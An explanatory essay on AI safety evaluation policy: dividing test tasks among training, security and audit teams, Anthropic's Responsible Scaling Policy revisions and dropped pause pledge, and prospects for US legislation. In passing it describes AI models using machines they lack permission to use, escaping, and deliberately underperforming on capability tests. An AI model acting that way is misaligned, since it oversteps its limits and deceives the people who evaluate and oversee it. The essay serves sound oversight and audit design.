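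Fist and colleagues are less sure than either side. They doubt that anyone yet knows whether slowing down would do more good than harm, and recommend preparing now. The government would first define when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed that threshold would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. Little would be lost if the danger never appeared, but the plan depends on measuring automation well, and METR's October study of Anthropic showed that a company may want to keep much of the best evidence secret.

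Any of these federal laws would be hard to pass. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the November elections. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need 4 Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. If every Democrat voted to override, that would require 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

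Wiblin expects that smaller measures, such as rules to protect model weights from theft and perhaps mandatory incident reports, could attract enough support from both parties. Congress could also question company staff under oath about unpublished safety tests, or put money for CAISSI into the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto. That money would help under almost any of the proposals, because a federal agency needs its own evaluators to run a mandatory test or judge whether a private assessor has run one properly.

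## Where do the needs of training, security and audit conflict?

A developer's training team, its security staff and an outside auditor may all want to use the same test. The training team wants fast, frequent and detailed results so it can find and fix faults. Security staff want to know the worst that a thief or the model itself could do. They also want few people to see the findings, because a list of working attacks would help attackers. The auditor wants a test that stays the same between visits and a record that outsiders can inspect.

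| | Training | Security | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What should we repair next? | How bad could a theft or an escape be? | Is the company's claim true? |
| Timing | Every few days or weeks | Before a checkpoint becomes dangerous | When the company makes the claim, and after major changes |
| Model tested | The latest checkpoint | A version without refusals, pushed to its limit | The version the claim is about |
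| Results wanted | Every failure, with logs | The worst case | All results, including failed and repeated tests |
| Who sees them | The whole team | As few people as possible | The auditor in full, the public in summary |
| Changes to the test | Frequent | Whenever a new attack appears | Rare, so that results stay comparable |

### Sharing 600 test tasks

Suppose a developer has 600 tasks in which a coding model could finish sooner by using a machine it has no permission to use. If the model never uses the machine, the formula for clean trials gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.5%. Dividing the tasks into three sets of 200, one each for training, the security gate and the audit, raises that bound to about 1.5% for each set.

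The single large set gives the better figure only until the training team starts using it. Suppose the team repairs the model until it passes all 600 tasks, but the model still fails 2% of new ones. The company would report a bound of 0.5%, a quarter of the true rate. With separate sets, the same model would have less than a 2% chance of passing 200 tasks that the training team had never used. Each separate set gives a weaker bound, but the gate and audit stay valid after training. If the model passes both, the company can combine their 400 tasks and claim a bound of about 0.75%.

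Splitting 600 tasks into three sets of 200 makes each set worse at detecting rare failures. A model that fails 0.5% of the time has about a 37% chance of passing all 200 new tasks, compared with 5% for 600. Giving each use its own 600 tasks would solve this, but if each task takes half a day to write, the 1,200 extra tasks would take 600 working days. An uneven split of the original 600 requires no extra tasks. The training team needs failures to learn from and doesn't need a statistical bound, so it could take 100 tasks and leave 250 each for the gate and the audit. If a model passed all 250 tasks in one of those sets, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1.2%.

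Dividing the tasks into sets may not be enough to make the sets independent. If the same engineers wrote all 600 tasks in the same style, the model could learn that style from the training set and pass the other two sets too, which is a form of overfitting. It is therefore better for different people to write each set. The developer also has to replace the gate set whenever the training team repairs the model in response to the gate set's results.

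### Early checkpoints or the final model

In the hacking case, testing a checkpoint in the sixth week helped both the training and security teams, while they could still change the run and protect the weights. But an auditor checking a claim about the released model needs to test that model. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that testers may learn little from running a benchmark on a model before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to particular tasks. A low early score is therefore weak evidence that the finished model will be safe.

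A developer can ease the conflict by varying the tests with the stage of training. It can run cheap automated tests on every checkpoint and reserve slow tests with human experts for the final model and checkpoints that approach a threshold. It can also briefly fine-tune an early checkpoint before testing it, to get a better idea of what the finished model will do.

Even a test of the final model goes out of date, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when any of those conditions changes. An auditor might say that a finding about a model's hacking ability holds until the company trains the model further or gives it a new tool. A company that updates its model every week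 would then rarely have a valid audit, so Brundage and colleagues also propose automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes.

Outsiders may still learn about internal models late. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. A training team that tests every two weeks would have two more sets of results by that deadline.

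### Openness or secrecy

Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible where feasible, but they also want to protect audit criteria from gaming. These aims conflict because publishing a test lets anyone repeat it but also lets developers train on it. One solution is to publish the method and a few old tasks while keeping the current tasks secret. Before testing begins, the auditor would publish a digital fingerprint of the secret set. When the auditor later retires the set and publishes it, readers can use the fingerprint to check that nobody changed the tasks after seeing the results. Tasks that would help real attackers may have to stay secret permanently, so readers couldn't check them this way.

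Results raise a similar problem, because the public normally gets only a summary or a redacted version. Anthropic has also narrowed access to full reports inside the company. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its policy promised unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. By July, the company promised them only to a group of at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version to other staff with regular clearance. It also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief reason for each.

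This seems a reasonable compromise, since 200 readers are enough for somebody to notice a misleading public version. But they are employees, and outsiders have to rely on them to speak up. Outsiders also cannot check some published numbers. InfoCom reports that OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores to help establish a common measure of progress, but calculated them with internal code. An auditor could run that code on a text she chooses and confirm that it works as described, without publishing the code or the text.

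### Fixed thresholds or expert judgement

Auditors can easily check a fixed threshold, but security experts want to be able to respond to attacks that nobody foresaw when the company set it. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified tests in advance, an elicitation effort of 1% of computing power and a sixfold safety buffer. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In its policy history, Anthropic (2026) also admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence.

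In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, because the company does some of the safety work without first having to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

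Even a numerical threshold requires interpretation. Version 3.0 set a threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of advance.

A developer can combine the two approaches by making the protective action automatic at a fixed score and letting experts be stricter than the rule. In the hacking case, 5 successes would stop the run, and the chair could also stop it at 4 if the logs worried her, but she would need the board's written approval to continue at 9. An auditor could count the exceptions and read the reasons for them. Choosing the test and the threshold still requires judgement, and if everyone who made those choices overlooked the same danger, the rule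 will not cover it.

### Thorough tests or release dates

A strict testing schedule can make the tests worse. Anthropic originally had to test its models every three months, and found that teams prioritized frequent tests over comprehensive ones and better methods. It once finished testing three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. Some of its tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, or less if effective computing power (which includes improvements in algorithms) grew fourfold sooner.

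A longer interval between tests needs a larger safety margin. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. To move from a three-month interval to a six-month one, the developer would therefore have to lower its threshold from about 59% of the danger level to about 35%. Otherwise it gets a better test but may run it after the model has reached the danger level.

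Combining quick, frequent tests with occasional thorough ones helps here too, provided that a worrying quick result automatically starts the thorough test. The developer can also wait for the evaluators' report before setting a release date. If it announces the date first, any problem the evaluators find could delay the release, which gives managers a reason to shorten the tests.

Some evidence will arrive too late for the model it concerns, as the results of Anthropic's laboratory trial did. Such a trial is still useful for checking the quick tests, because it shows whether the skills they measure make a difference in a laboratory. The Forum recommends using human studies in this way at various stages. However, before a trial of the newer model is possible, somebody has to decide whether to release it, and waiting puts the developer at a disadvantage to its competitors.

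### Competition and Anthropic's pause pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the earlier pledge to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready. The company's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if a careful company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

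Anthropic's announcement adds that the old policy might have required safeguards that no company could build alone. It cites RAND's view that security against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and competitors to act. But the test results were ambiguous, and the US government was more interested in competitiveness. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the levels.

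The new policy still requires a delay in two situations. Both concern models that could dramatically accelerate AI research:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |

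Neither commitment applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. Such a race may well be the most likely situation, since the leading American companies are so closely matched. The commitments therefore apply mainly when Anthropic would lose relatively little by waiting.

A sceptic could say that Anthropic withdrew its promise just before keeping it might have become burdensome. The timing fits, since the company says it chose to change the policy before its models reached the higher levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by a member of Anthropic's staff, predicts that some people will be upset about the loss of hard commitments. The post says that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But it concedes that readers could easily have got the impression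 that the company had bound itself. Even a revocable pledge has some value, because the company has to withdraw it publicly and explain why.

Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit, and version 3.4 added that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover. Neither sentence gives an auditor anything to check. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why Anthropic would notice this in time, or why it would then stop. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant developers. Amodei's answer would show how much of Anthropic's case depends on its competitors.

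Other critics object to more than the lost pledge. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and some of them think it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

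Anthropic's later conduct partly answers these critics. It postponed pre-training its next model because it wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, LessWrong). This is close to what the old pledge would have required, but Anthropic did it voluntarily. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

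The policy's non-binding public goals may also have helped. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that found at least as many serious ways past its safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic chose the goal and carried out the comparison itself.

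The evidence on competition is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, also slowed down in 2026 rather than racing ahead. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts that decision with Meta's approach. OpenAI's leaders say the pause hurt their competitive position, and that they had to decide without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards, which is the problem Anthropic described. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced its delay. A single day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors will tolerate a six-week delay.

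Overall, Anthropic's conduct supports its claim that it would still delay work without a pledge. It also supports the critics' complaint that outsiders cannot predict when it will do so, because the company chose both the standard and the length of the delay. Anthropic has not publicly faced the hardest case, in which it has a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards and a competitor is about to overtake it. It could have kept a limited pledge for that case, for example to pause for up to 60 days whatever its competitors did, and for longer only if they paused too. That would have limited what Anthropic could lose by waiting, while leaving auditors a commitment to enforce.

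### A division of labour

Capability tests are the easiest to share because errors in their results usually lead to extra caution. If the answers leak into the training data, the model will probably score too high and the company will protect it more than necessary. The main exception is a model that deliberately performs badly, which makes it look less capable than it is, so auditors should still repeat some capability tests with their own tasks. A leaked alignment or safeguard test is more dangerous because it makes the model look safer than it is.

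| Material | Who may use it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Automated capability tests | Training, security and audit | Nobody trains the model on the tasks |
| Simulated networks, testing software and laboratory trials | Training, security and audit | The auditor can inspect the setup and add her own tasks |
| Logs of incidents and test results | Training, security and audit | Nobody can alter or delete them |
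| Tests for finding and repairing faults | Training | The auditor sees a record of the repairs |
| Alignment and safeguard tests for a gate | A separate testing team | The training team learns only whether the model passed, unless the testers retire the tasks |
| Working attacks on the company's defences | Security, and a few vetted auditors | The public learns only how serious they are and whether the company has fixed them |
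| The auditor's own tasks | The auditor | The developer sees them only after she has reached her conclusion |

The training team can choose which faults to repair and how. Someone outside that team should decide whether a model has passed a gate, what happens when a test produces no usable result, and whether the model may have access to the company's own systems. Security staff should control access to the weights, even when this slows research. The auditor needs the final say over her own conclusions.

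Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a risk report and any plans that depend on it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. This extra approval is useful because managers under competitive pressure are likely to find that argument persuasive. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers.

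The policy has become weaker in one respect. Version 3.0 required separate internal reviewers to look for weaknesses in a risk report, while version 3.4 requires only internal feedback. The people who wrote the report could now meet the requirement by collecting comments from their own colleagues.

Stopping work should also be easier than restarting it. In the hacking case, the head of training, the head of security and the engineer on call could each stop the run alone. Restarting it would require approval from the chair of the safety committee, who does not report to the head of training. Raising the threshold from 5 networks while the run is waiting would require the board's approval. The auditor would receive the old threshold, the new one and the reasons for the change on the same day.
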